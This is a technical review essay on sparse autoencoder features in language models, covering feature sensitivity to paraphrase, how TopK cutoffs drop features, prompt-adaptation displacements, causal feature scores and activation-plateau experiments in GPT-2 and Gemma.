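Tian and colleagues left out any description of the feature because automatic descriptions are often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the description is just "Tom", passages written from it will often fail to activate the feature. The feature will then look unreliable, even though only its description is wrong. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials, where adding descriptions made the generated passages less likely to activate the feature.

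A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor passages. To check, people compared 102 passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. The samples were small (62 and 24 passages) and one of the paper's authors helped with the rating, but poor writing doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures.

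Some failures may occur because the key word appears early in the passage. In about 30% of the generated passages, at most five tokens preceded the token meant to activate the feature, and these passages failed more often. A human rater reads the whole passage, but the feature's activation on that token can depend only on the text up to that point.

### Most features were reliable, but less so in wide dictionaries

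Tian and colleagues looked most closely at a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the generated passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. So a feature with a clear theme can still be inactive on most texts about that theme, but only a few percent were.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of SAE tested. One possible cause is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. Because of this decline, a wider dictionary can lower the feature overlap between two texts even when they mean the same thing.

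These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity. Tian and colleagues excluded features with too few examples and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their examples after the passages were shortened. They had a good reason, since shortening may remove context that a feature needs. But the filter excluded 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in the widest ones. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. An overlap score has no such filter, so it includes the features that depend on distant context.

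High sensitivity in this test also doesn't guarantee that a feature survives a paraphrase. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to preserve every consistent trait of the examples, including their wording, so a feature for the word "wait" could score close to 1 even though a paraphrase without that word would switch it off. *Beyond Token Scale* tested whether SAE features could detect backtracking, where reasoning abandons one approach and tries another. "Wait" is a typical cue, but a writer can backtrack without it. With the cue words removed, two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5% of the backtracking, while an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%.

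### How one feature can push out another

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* uses real paraphrases and defines sensitivity more strictly, as the probability that a feature active on the original text is still active on the paraphrase. It mainly concerns TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest scores (pre-activations).

The table compares four invented features on a sentence about an injured footballer and on a more formal paraphrase, with k = 3. The last column shows the result if the SAE used JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 instead.

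| Feature | Score on original | Score on paraphrase | TopK, k = 3 | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 9 | 9 | Stays active | Stays active |
| Named person | 6 | 6 | Stays active | Stays active |
| Injury | 2.1 | 2.1 | Switches off | Stays active |
| Formal style | 0.4 | 2.4 | Switches on | Switches on |

The "injury" feature has the same score in both versions, but under TopK, "formal style" replaces it among the active features. The TopK overlap is therefore 2/4, compared with 3/4 for JumpReLU, where all the original features stay active. Someone reading the TopK result might conclude that the paraphrase had left out the injury.

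To measure such losses, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase pieces of web text and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They ran both versions through GPT-2 Small, averaged each text's token vectors, and fed the averages to SAEs they had trained with three values of k at each of three widths.

| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a very small gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
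| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of a large sample of vectors. The last column gives the share of texts on which the scores ranked k and k + 1 differed by less than 0.01. Quadrupling the width hardly changed sensitivity. Raising k improved reconstruction but lowered sensitivity, so an SAE chosen for accurate reconstruction may be worse for measuring overlap. Common features, active on at least half of the vectors, were much steadier, with sensitivities above 0.95 in the main comparison.

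The best predictor of whether a feature was lost after the paraphrase was how far its score exceeded the cutoff on the original text. In the eighth of cases closest to the cutoff, 94% were lost, compared with 0.6% in the eighth furthest from it.

### Competition is only part of the explanation

A feature with a positive score falls out of the top k only if at least k others score higher. TopK SAEs of this kind also set negative scores to zero, and the researchers point out that when k is large, the kth-highest score is often negative. On such a text, every feature with a positive score is in the top k, so a feature can drop out only if its own score falls to zero or below.

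The published rankings suggest that this happened often at k = 128. In the fourth of the eight groups, the average rank fell from 72 to 99, still inside the top 128, yet 68% of the features dropped out. Many of them probably had weak scores that turned negative. Training with a larger k may produce more features that are barely active.

A JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, in which each feature activates by its own threshold, independently of the others, showed the same pattern. The share of features that dropped out was 62% among those closest to their thresholds and 1.5% among those furthest away. The average across all groups, weighted by size, was about 24%. This is almost the same as the 23% loss implied by Karne's overlap for English paraphrases, although the models and the methods of reading the text differed.

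These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. The most likely reason is the difference in examples. Ten of Tian and colleagues' 15 passages for each feature were the ones that activated it most strongly, so they mostly tested clear cases. The paraphrase study counted every active feature, however weak, as an overlap score does, so its figures are a better guide to how much of an active set will survive a paraphrase.

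### Retention on the wrong paraphrase

Rare features that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase in 69% of cases. As a baseline, the same features were active on a paraphrase of a different text in 45% of cases.

The 45% is surprisingly high. By definition, a rare feature is active on at most 5% of vectors, so an unrelated text should seldom activate it. This may be because the researchers appear to have measured frequency on single tokens but retention on averages over whole texts. Averaging removes much of what distinguishes one text from another. The SAEs were also trained to reconstruct single tokens, so their features may behave differently on averages, and the exact sensitivities may not carry over to studies that analyze one token at a time.

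### Training features to keep their places

The proposed repair, pairwise rank stabilisation, adds a penalty during training. For each feature i that is active on the original text, the penalty is

λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, weighted toward the higher ones. The penalty is zero if aᵢ(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least γ. Otherwise it grows with the shortfall from B(x′) + γ, and λ sets its strength. With γ = 0.01, a feature that scores 2.1 when B(x′) is 2.3 has a shortfall of 0.21. Training then raises the feature's score or lowers the scores averaged in B(x′).

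| Model and texts | Sensitivity of rare features before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2 Small, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The fairest estimate of the gain for GPT-2 is 8.8 percentage points, measured on new texts. The repair barely changed reconstruction, whereas a cruder method, which pushed all the selected features away from the cutoff, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive. Even after the repair, rare features failed to survive the new paraphrases about 45% of the time, and the repair did not improve the results for Gemma.

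A more serious limitation is that the repaired features are hardly better at separating a paraphrase of the same text from a paraphrase of another. In GPT-2, the repair raised retention on true paraphrases from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised activity on mismatched ones from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap grew by only one point, which is within the margin of error. A researcher who compared overlap with a matched baseline would therefore gain little from the repair.

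### A copyright study that relies on feature similarity

Some researchers already use SAE features to certify that a paraphrase has kept its meaning. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could defeat membership inference attacks by paraphrasing texts before training on them. These attacks are meant to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and a copyright owner might want to use one as evidence in court.

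For this they needed paraphrases with different wording and the same meaning. They had language models rewrite the documents, and they measured the preservation of meaning with a semantic persistence score (SPS):

SPS = (1/K) Σₖ f(sₖ) · f(s̃ₖ) / (‖f(sₖ)‖ ‖f(s̃ₖ)‖)

The score is the average cosine similarity between the SAE activations for each original passage, f(sₖ), and those for its paraphrase, f(s̃ₖ), across the K prose passages of a document. The main experiments used an SAE for Gemma-2B, which was not one of the models under attack.

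Because cosine similarity uses activation values, weak features that appear or disappear have little effect. In the football example, the TopK activations change from (9, 6, 2.1, 0) to (9, 6, 0, 2.4). The Jaccard overlap is 0.5, but the cosine similarity is 0.96. SPS is therefore less vulnerable to the instability near the cutoff, but a few strong features can dominate it. If a negation left the original four activations unchanged and added a fifth feature with an activation of 5, the similarity would still be 0.91, even though the new sentence would contradict the original.

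### Is the argument circular?

Ertan and colleagues include a high SPS in their definition of semantic equivalence. They also use SPS to select paraphrases, generating up to three versions of a document and keeping the one that best balances high SPS with low word overlap. They then cite the SPS of the selected paraphrases as evidence that they preserve the original meaning. This is circular unless something else shows that SPS tracks meaning. The definition is a bigger problem than the selection, because choosing from at most three versions can't have inflated the scores much.

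Ertan and colleagues did not use human evaluation, which they call informative but too expensive to scale. They rely on SPS and language-model judges instead. Their main support for SPS is a comparison with a second kind of paraphrase, which also removes headings and other structure and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders. SPS was lower for this second kind in every dataset, with every SAE they tried. At the layer used in the main experiments, it averaged 0.564, compared with 0.669 for the first kind.

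This shows that SPS responds when facts are removed, but not whether it responds to the change in meaning or the change in wording. Deleting names and numbers also removes words that the paraphrase shared with the original. Ertan and colleagues' measure of word overlap was lower for the stripped version in all 15 combinations of dataset and paraphrasing model, so a score that only counted shared words would have passed the same test.

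They also conclude that both versions meet their definition of semantic equivalence. In one example, the paraphrase of a comment about a minimum-wage rise of less than 15% omits the figure. Under Karne's rules for the native speakers, leaving out a number changes the meaning. If a score can be "high" for such a text, it measures something looser than preserved meaning. Ertan and colleagues accept that no single SPS threshold works for every model, but without a threshold or a score for unrelated texts, it is hard to say what counts as high.

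Scores from language-model judges provide some independent evidence, because the judges don't use SAE features. They graded answers from models trained on the original or paraphrased texts. The average scores out of 100 were 49.5 for the originals, 52.8 for the ordinary paraphrases and 49.1 for the stripped ones. But a model with no training on these texts scored 47.8. Since training on the originals added only 1.7 points, the test was probably too insensitive to detect much loss of content. The question writers were also told not to rely on names and exact values, which the stripped texts lack.

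Retrieval experiments in *Beyond Token Scale* partly support comparing texts by their SAE activations. The task was to find another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. The best token-level SAE ranked the right passage among its top five candidates 64.1% of the time, so the activations reflect more than shared vocabulary. However, two passages from one document usually cover the same topic but make different claims, so this result is a reason to expect a high SPS for texts on the same subject, whether or not they agree.

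The finding about copyright may well still be right. With a light form of fine-tuning, the paraphrases reduced the attacks' average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.58, a result that doesn't depend on SPS. The low rejection rate among Karne's English paraphrases also suggests that current language models usually paraphrase English faithfully. But the use of SPS as proof that the paraphrases are faithful lacks support. Ertan and colleagues could test it in a small study by asking people to judge a few hundred paraphrases, including some with a reversed claim or a changed number, and checking whether the score separates the faithful ones from the others.

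## Optimised prompts compared with meaningless padding

Mei and Ma found that even an irrelevant sentence in front of a prompt can replace almost half of the active features. A study of useful additions therefore needs a useless one as a control. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to a task in three ways and measured how far each adaptation moved the residual stream. As a control, they made the same measurements on a prompt with padding of matched length.

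The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, labelled online comments from the Civil Comments dataset as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking someone's identity. A comment could have several labels, and about a third of the comments had none. The score for each comment was F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found.

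### Three ways to adapt the model

All three adaptations change only the model's context, not its weights. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, has a language model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. One of its instructions was about 1,850 tokens long and included, for example, the point that anger alone is not a threat. Prompt tuning learns a series of vectors and puts them before the prompt's token embeddings. These vectors act like extra tokens but need not match any real word.

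Prefix tuning adds learned key and value vectors to attention at every layer. In attention, each position's query vector is compared with the key vectors of the positions it can attend to, and the match determines how much of each value vector is added to its output. The learned vectors can therefore influence the computation throughout the model without adding positions to the residual stream.

With the largest training set, GEPA scored 0.660, prompt tuning 0.802 and prefix tuning 0.812, compared with 0.609 for the original instruction. These scores ignore the order of the labels. Under a stricter rule that also required the right order, the original instruction scored only 0.284 and GEPA 0.619. Ignoring the order removed about 85% of GEPA's gain, so its rewritten instruction seems to have mostly taught the model how to set out its answer. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning kept their scores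 under the stricter rule and improved the choice of labels itself.

### Padding moved the residual stream too

Aleksandrov and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt across 1,000 comments. The table gives their results at layer 18. The relative distances come from the formula √(2(1 − cosine similarity)), which assumes the vectors kept their length.

| Version of the prompt | Cosine similarity with the original | Relative distance | Share of displacement energy in the average | Task score |
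|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.961 | 0.28 | 0.484 | Below the original |
| GEPA | 0.902 | 0.44 | 0.636 | 0.660 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.830 | 0.58 | 0.569 | 0.802 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 1.00 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

Padding moved the vectors by more than a quarter of their length and made the model worse at the task, so distance from the original prompt does not show whether a change helped. The four altered prompts in the table rank in the same order by distance and by score, so a comparison of the three adaptations alone would suggest that moving further is better. The original prompt does not fit this pattern, because its distance is zero and it scores higher than the padding.

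The fourth column measures how much the displacements for different comments share a direction, which is another possible sign of a useful change. Energy here means squared length. If two comments have displacements of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), with an energy of 9. The two displacements have an average energy of 10, so the shared part accounts for 90%. At layer 6, the shared part was 95% to 98% for all four prompts. By layer 18 it fell to between 48% and 68%, with padding somewhat lower than the adaptations but not clearly different in kind. After the average was subtracted, the remainder was spread over about 500 directions under padding and 476 to 573 under the adaptations.

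A third test used linear classifiers trained to predict the correct labels from the vectors. Classifiers trained on vectors from the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those vectors, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on vectors from the adapted prompts. New classifiers trained on the adapted vectors scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information about the comment was still present, but in a form that the original classifiers could not use. Padding caused a similar drop in the original classifiers' scores.

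A control prompt does not always change SAE features as much as the prompt being tested. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reminders meant to stop models from seeing correlations that the evidence does not support. Its control was a reminder of about the same length that only asked for a clear, properly formatted answer. The control produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the features. This may differ from the padding result because the study compared features for positive behaviour with features for negative behaviour. Measuring one relevant contrast can distinguish a reminder from a control even if both move the whole vector a long way.

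### Adding the average displacement

If an adaptation worked by pushing every comment's vector in the same direction, adding that push to the original vectors should reproduce the gain. Aleksandrov and colleagues averaged the displacements over N comments,

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

and added a multiple of v once, at the last token of the original prompt. For prefix tuning this recovered 1.9% of the gain in task score, the same as a random direction of equal length. For GEPA it recovered 2.3%, against 2.4% for the random direction, though GEPA's gain was so small that this estimate is very uncertain.

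These additions were 5% to 20% as long as the original vectors, while the displacement from prefix tuning at layer 18 was about as long as the original vector. Their small size could explain their weak effect, but larger additions did little better. Adding the average displacement from prefix tuning at every token of the answer recovered about 9% of the gain, even though the researchers chose the layer and strength on the same comments they used for scoring. Adding the full average at the last layer lowered the score below the original's for all six adapted models tested.

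### Adding each comment's own displacement

The next experiment used each comment's own displacement. For a source adaptation S and a target adaptation T, it added the difference x_T − x_S to the source's vector x_S at the last token of the prompt, after block 20 (the blocks are the layers, numbered from 0 to 25). This replaces the source's vector with the target's, since x_S + (x_T − x_S) = x_T. The remaining blocks then ran as usual.

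The measure of success was how closely the model's probabilities for the next token matched the target's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as q becomes a worse approximation of p. With p_S, p_T and p_R for the source, the target and the result of the replacement, the transfer score is

R = 1 − Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_R) / Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

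where both sums run over the comments. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the target gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the source gives it 0.4. The table shows the score for several outcomes on this one comment.

| Probability after the replacement | Remaining divergence | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.832 | −1.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.335 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
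| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The score rises faster than the probability. Moving the probability halfway from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.73, and moving it three quarters of the way gives 0.92. When there are many comments, the comments on which the two adaptations disagree most have the most weight, because the score sums the divergences before dividing.

The average score over both directions was 0.917 for GEPA paired with prompt tuning, and 0.832 for GEPA paired with prefix tuning. So one vector near the end of the model accounted for most of the difference between two adaptations in the first token of the answer.

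A high score is not very surprising, because after the last block the next-token probabilities depend only on this vector, so replacing it there would give a score of exactly 1. At block 20, the outcome can differ from the target only because the last five blocks still attend to the source's context. The result shows that most of the relevant information had reached the last token by then, but not that the displacement was useful. The same replacement with a vector from the padded prompt would presumably transfer the padding's worse answers.

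The two experiments also had different tests of success. The average displacement had to improve complete answers, while the individual displacements had to reproduce probabilities for one token. Aleksandrov and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a third experiment, where they trained a correction to the last block's vector at each token of the answer. One version added the same learned vector b every time. The other added Wx + b, where W is a learned matrix and x is the current vector under the original prompt, so the correction could differ between comments. The original prompt scored 0.617 in this test.

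| Adaptation imitated | Same correction every time | Correction that depends on the vector | Adapted model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.604 | 0.759 | 0.777 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.543 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

For the two learned methods, the constant correction was worse than no correction, while the correction that depended on the vector recovered 89% and 79% of the gain. This is evidence that the useful part of a displacement varies between comments. The average displacement over a dataset, and the length of that average, therefore give little information about what the prompt change did for a particular text.

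### How much of a displacement the features recover

Aleksandrov and colleagues then passed the displacements through SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for Gemma 2. They encoded and decoded both vectors, subtracted one reconstruction from the other and compared the result with the true displacement. The part that the features miss is the change in reconstruction error, r(x′) − r(x). The recovered energy is

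q = 1 − Σ ‖r(x′) − r(x)‖² / Σ ‖x′ − x‖²

In the worked example with three features and a threshold of 1, moving from (5, 1.1, 0) to (10, 1.1, 0) gives q = 1 because the features capture the whole move. Moving from the same starting point to (5, 1.1, 0.9) gives q = 0 because they capture none of it. Moving from there to (5, 0.9, 0) instead changes the vector by only 0.2 but the reconstruction error by 0.9, so q = 1 − 0.81/0.04, or about −19. In that case, assuming no displacement would be far more accurate than using the decoded features.

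At the last block, the recovered energy was 0.421 for prompt tuning, 0.582 for prefix tuning and 0.616 for GEPA. It could be negative in the early layers, as in the last example, so the researchers limited this analysis to late layers.

This happened even though replacing a single vector with its SAE reconstruction changed the task score by at most 0.014. An error that is small compared with a vector can be large compared with the difference between two similar vectors. Suppose the reconstruction error has 10% of a vector's energy, and the errors before and after the prompt change are unrelated. The change in error then has 20% of the vector's energy, so q is positive only if the displacement is longer than about 45% (√0.2) of the vector's length. The displacements in the table above for padding and GEPA would both be too short. Real errors on similar vectors are probably similar and partly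 cancel, which lowers this threshold, but small displacements are still the hardest to recover.

Rewording a sentence or adding a comma probably moves the activation vector only slightly, at least in the early layers. A change in the set of active features there may reflect features crossing their thresholds more than the direction in which the vector moved. Low overlap between the active sets in an early layer is therefore weak evidence about the displacement unless the researcher has also checked the recovered energy. That check requires only the two vectors and the SAE, which the researcher already has from computing the active sets.

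### What the features transfer

Recovered energy weights every part of a displacement equally, but the later layers may use only some of it. Aleksandrov and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment, replacing the true difference with the decoded change in the features. They also tried a version limited to the 128 features that changed most on 32 other comments.

| What they added to the source's vector | GEPA and prompt tuning | GEPA and prefix tuning |
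|---|---|---|
| The exact difference | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| The difference decoded from all features | 0.868 | 0.708 |
| The difference decoded from 128 features | 0.688 | 0.536 |

The full set of features preserved most of the effect, so an SAE can miss much of a displacement's energy and still keep much of what affects the next-token prediction. The exact amounts can't be compared directly, because the researchers measured energy and transfer on different sets of adapted models.

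The 128 features did less well than you would think from their scores. In the two-token example, a score of 0.536 means covering only about a third of the distance between the two probabilities. There is no score for 128 features chosen another way, so it is unclear whether a different set would have transferred more than the features that changed most.

### Features that change and features that have an effect

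*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives reasons to expect that a different choice would do better. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour using observational scores, which are correlations or similar statistics that measure how activations vary with the behaviour across ordinary prompts. A causal score instead measures how the output changes when someone changes the feature.

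Suppose two entries of a vector are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Observing ordinary prompts can never reveal this, because they never change one entry without the other. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction that the observed prompts don't cover, no observational score can determine the size of the effect or even its sign.

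Inside a model whose weights are available, the gradient supplies the missing information. For activations H, an output F(H) and an edit Δ(H), the causal score is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each entry of H, so its product with the edit approximates the resulting change in the output. E is the average over prompts. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

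In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An observational score ranked 39 features for this kind of question. Switching off the top feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit was a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required the causal method to perform better, and the contrast was much smaller for similar questions about Lebanon and Italy.

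Across four models and eleven tasks, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases when single features were switched off. A linear fit to the observed activations was correct in only 17% to 35%. This is below chance because the fit used only the last token and predicted no change for features that were inactive there, which counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% to 37% of the selected features had a real effect that the fit put at or near zero, nearly always because they were inactive at the last token. An active set measured only at the last token omits such features too.

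Sets of features chosen by their causal score also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by the more elaborate observational score used in the Turkish example was less certain. The gradient is reliable only for fairly small edits. When the researchers pushed features by five times their maximum activation, the gradient identified the most influential feature in 5 of 28 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

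MeanRSS and the method used to choose the 128 features both rank features by how much they change between prompts, without measuring how they affect the output. Mei and Ma found that the size of a feature change was a poor guide to lost classifier margins. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) calls for testing SAE features by intervening on them in the task at hand, and for checking that the SAE's reconstruction preserves the relevant signal. For the comment classifier, researchers could choose 128 features by their causal scores and compare the transfer with the 0.688 and 0.536 obtained from the features that changed most.

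## Activation changes of equal length with unequal effects

Residual distance counts every direction equally, so two prompt changes that move a vector by the same length get the same score, even if one strongly affects the later layers and the other barely does. Researchers have tested how much direction matters by keeping the prompt fixed and editing the vector directly. They move it by a chosen length in a chosen direction and measure how much the rest of the computation changes.

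### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Much of this work goes back to Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They ran ten-token pieces of web text through GPT-2 Small and edited the last token's vector as it entered the second of the model's 12 layers. In one version, they rotated the vector in a chosen direction without changing its length. They measured the effect mainly by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit.

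With random directions, the divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose quickly. Rotating a vector by an angle θ moves it by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so a 40° rotation moves it by 0.68 times its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

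The plateau also ended sooner when they moved a real vector towards the activation from an unrelated text than when they moved it towards an artificial vector. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured this gap on 1,000 prompts in a similar set-up. They moved each vector in steps of length 0.5 and noted the step at which the vector after the last layer changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 (a distance of about 21) for movement towards a real activation and step 52 (about 26) for movement towards an artificial one. A typical activation had a length of about 56. The standard deviation was about 10 steps in both cases, so the two distributions overlap considerably.

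The proposed explanation is that later layers need some way to suppress interference between feature directions, such as filtering out weak readings. Suppose they filter out any reading below 1. A displacement of length 3 along one feature's direction gives a reading of 3, which has an effect. If the same length is spread evenly over 16 perpendicular feature directions, each reading is only 0.75, so the displacement has no effect. A random direction would have little effect because it spreads the displacement thinly over many features.

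Part of the plateau comes from using KL divergence to measure the effect. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a similar step-like curve even when the edit comes right before the output, where no later layers remain to suppress its effect. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the curve starts out flat in any smooth model. When they measured Euclidean distance after the last layer instead, the effect first grew slowly, in proportion to the length of the edit, and then rose sharply.

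### Replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction

An SAE's reconstruction error is also a displacement, from the original vector x to the reconstruction x̂. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared this displacement with random ones of the same length, using SAEs for GPT-2 Small and about two million tokens of text. Replacing the residual-stream vectors at one layer with their reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, by average KL divergence, as moving them the same distance in a random direction.

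Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions affected predictions more than random changes of the same size, even after correcting for SAEs often making vectors slightly too short. Errors accumulating across tokens did not explain the gap either, because a reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random change when Gurnee edited a single token and measured the next prediction. The gap varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a random change and some doing far more.

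This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs, but a reply to the post offered a more favorable explanation. If SAE features roughly match the directions that the later layers use, a small error in the features' activation values will move the activation along those directions, while a random displacement will be nearly perpendicular to all of them. The large effect would then suggest that the SAE had found roughly the right directions.

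### More realistic random changes

The result depends heavily on how the random displacements are chosen. Gurnee's were equally likely to point in any direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the later layers respond to only 50 of the 768 dimensions. A random displacement would have, on average, 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. A displacement of the same length between two real activations could have most of its squared length in them, and so have a much larger effect.

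Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tried more realistic baselines and found a flaw in the earlier work on plateaus. The flaw is that moving from x towards another activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which removes some of x as well as adding some of y. Lee and Heimersheim instead used y − z, the difference between two activations unrelated to x, first with real activations and then with artificial ones whose mean and covariance matched the real ones. They changed the vectors entering GPT-2 Small's seventh layer by lengths of up to 101, on about two million tokens. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

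Directions that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than directions that did not. Once Lee and Heimersheim removed the subtraction, real and artificial activations gave almost the same results. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 post saying he is less confident in the finding about sensitive directions. The early result is doubtful but not refuted, because both directions in that comparison subtracted the original activation, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain why one took effect sooner. A longer version of the study also reports that the subtraction made little difference for edits at an earlier layer when the effect was measured as Euclidean distance after the last layer.

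The new baselines changed the conclusion about SAE reconstruction more clearly. The reconstruction still had a much larger effect than a displacement in a uniformly random direction, but generally about the same effect as a realistic displacement of equal length. The match was good at the layer studied most and varied at other layers. The reconstruction errors therefore no longer look pathological, but they aren't harmless, and Jaccard overlap doesn't measure them.

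### Moving along SAE features

Lee and Heimersheim also moved vectors along the decoder directions of features that were inactive in the text. All the SAEs' features had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than the realistic baseline. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects, though the longer version of the study cautions that these features may simply lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

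Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by replacing each active SAE feature of a real activation with another that is active about as often, keeping the activation values. When they moved an activation towards these artificial ones in steps, the last layer changed fastest at step 50 on average, close to the 52 for artificial vectors built without SAE features. When they also chose replacements that preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others, the average fell to 43, close to the 41 for real activations. Much of that drop came from shorter distances to the target, and it shrank when they measured steps as a share of the whole distance. Neither kind of artificial activation had a plateau as wide as those around real ones.

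This suggests that the combination of features matters as well as the individual features. If a prompt change replaces a third of the active features, an overlap score is the same whether or not the resulting combination occurs in ordinary text.

### Contrastive directions

A later post by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, published before May 2026, tested directions with a known meaning, called contrastive directions. Each was the difference between the average activations for two sets of 30 prompts that differed in one respect. The pairs of sets contrasted English with Mandarin versions of the same text, Python with Haskell code, and male with female subjects. These directions resemble the average displacements between prompts in the previous section, but the paired prompts isolate one difference.

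The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. For each contrast, they rotated the last token's vector in ten new prompts at an early layer and measured the Euclidean distance this caused at the second-to-last layer. They compared three kinds of direction:

- the contrastive direction, towards the opposite set (for example, from English towards Mandarin)
- ten of the SAE features most active on the prompt
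- differences between the activations of random web texts.

The contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the SAE features or the random directions. The SAE features mostly behaved like the random directions. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain this, since features picked at random and features typical of the opposite set gave similar results. For Llama and Qwen, the published curves cover only the change from English to Mandarin, which is a large change for a model.

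In Qwen 3, the share of Mandarin tokens in the generated text also peaked near the rotation where the internal response peaked, reaching around 80% at about 20°.

In a larger set of tests, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added contrastive directions to activations at 109 settings and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted as intended. The average gain was 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random directions of the same length. The random directions could still have changed the output in ways the score didn't count, so a further control used random directions that disrupted the output on unrelated prompts as much as the contrastive ones did. The contrastive directions still produced a substantially larger gain.

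### Pure directions compared with mixtures

A direction might have a large effect just because activations vary a lot along it. A stricter test asks whether the model is more sensitive to the direction itself than to mixtures of it with another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, took pairs of nearly perpendicular directions and found the smallest rotation that produced a set response along each. They then did the same for mixtures of the two and fitted the exponent p in

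(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the rotation angles needed for the two pure directions, s is the sine of the angle needed for the mixture, and φ sets the proportions, with 45° for an even mixture. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs

s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2 the ratio is 1, so mixing makes no difference. For p above 2, the mixture has to go further. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, and the last column applies the formula to the mean exponents.

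| Kind of direction | Mean p | Extra movement for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Optimised to have a large effect | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

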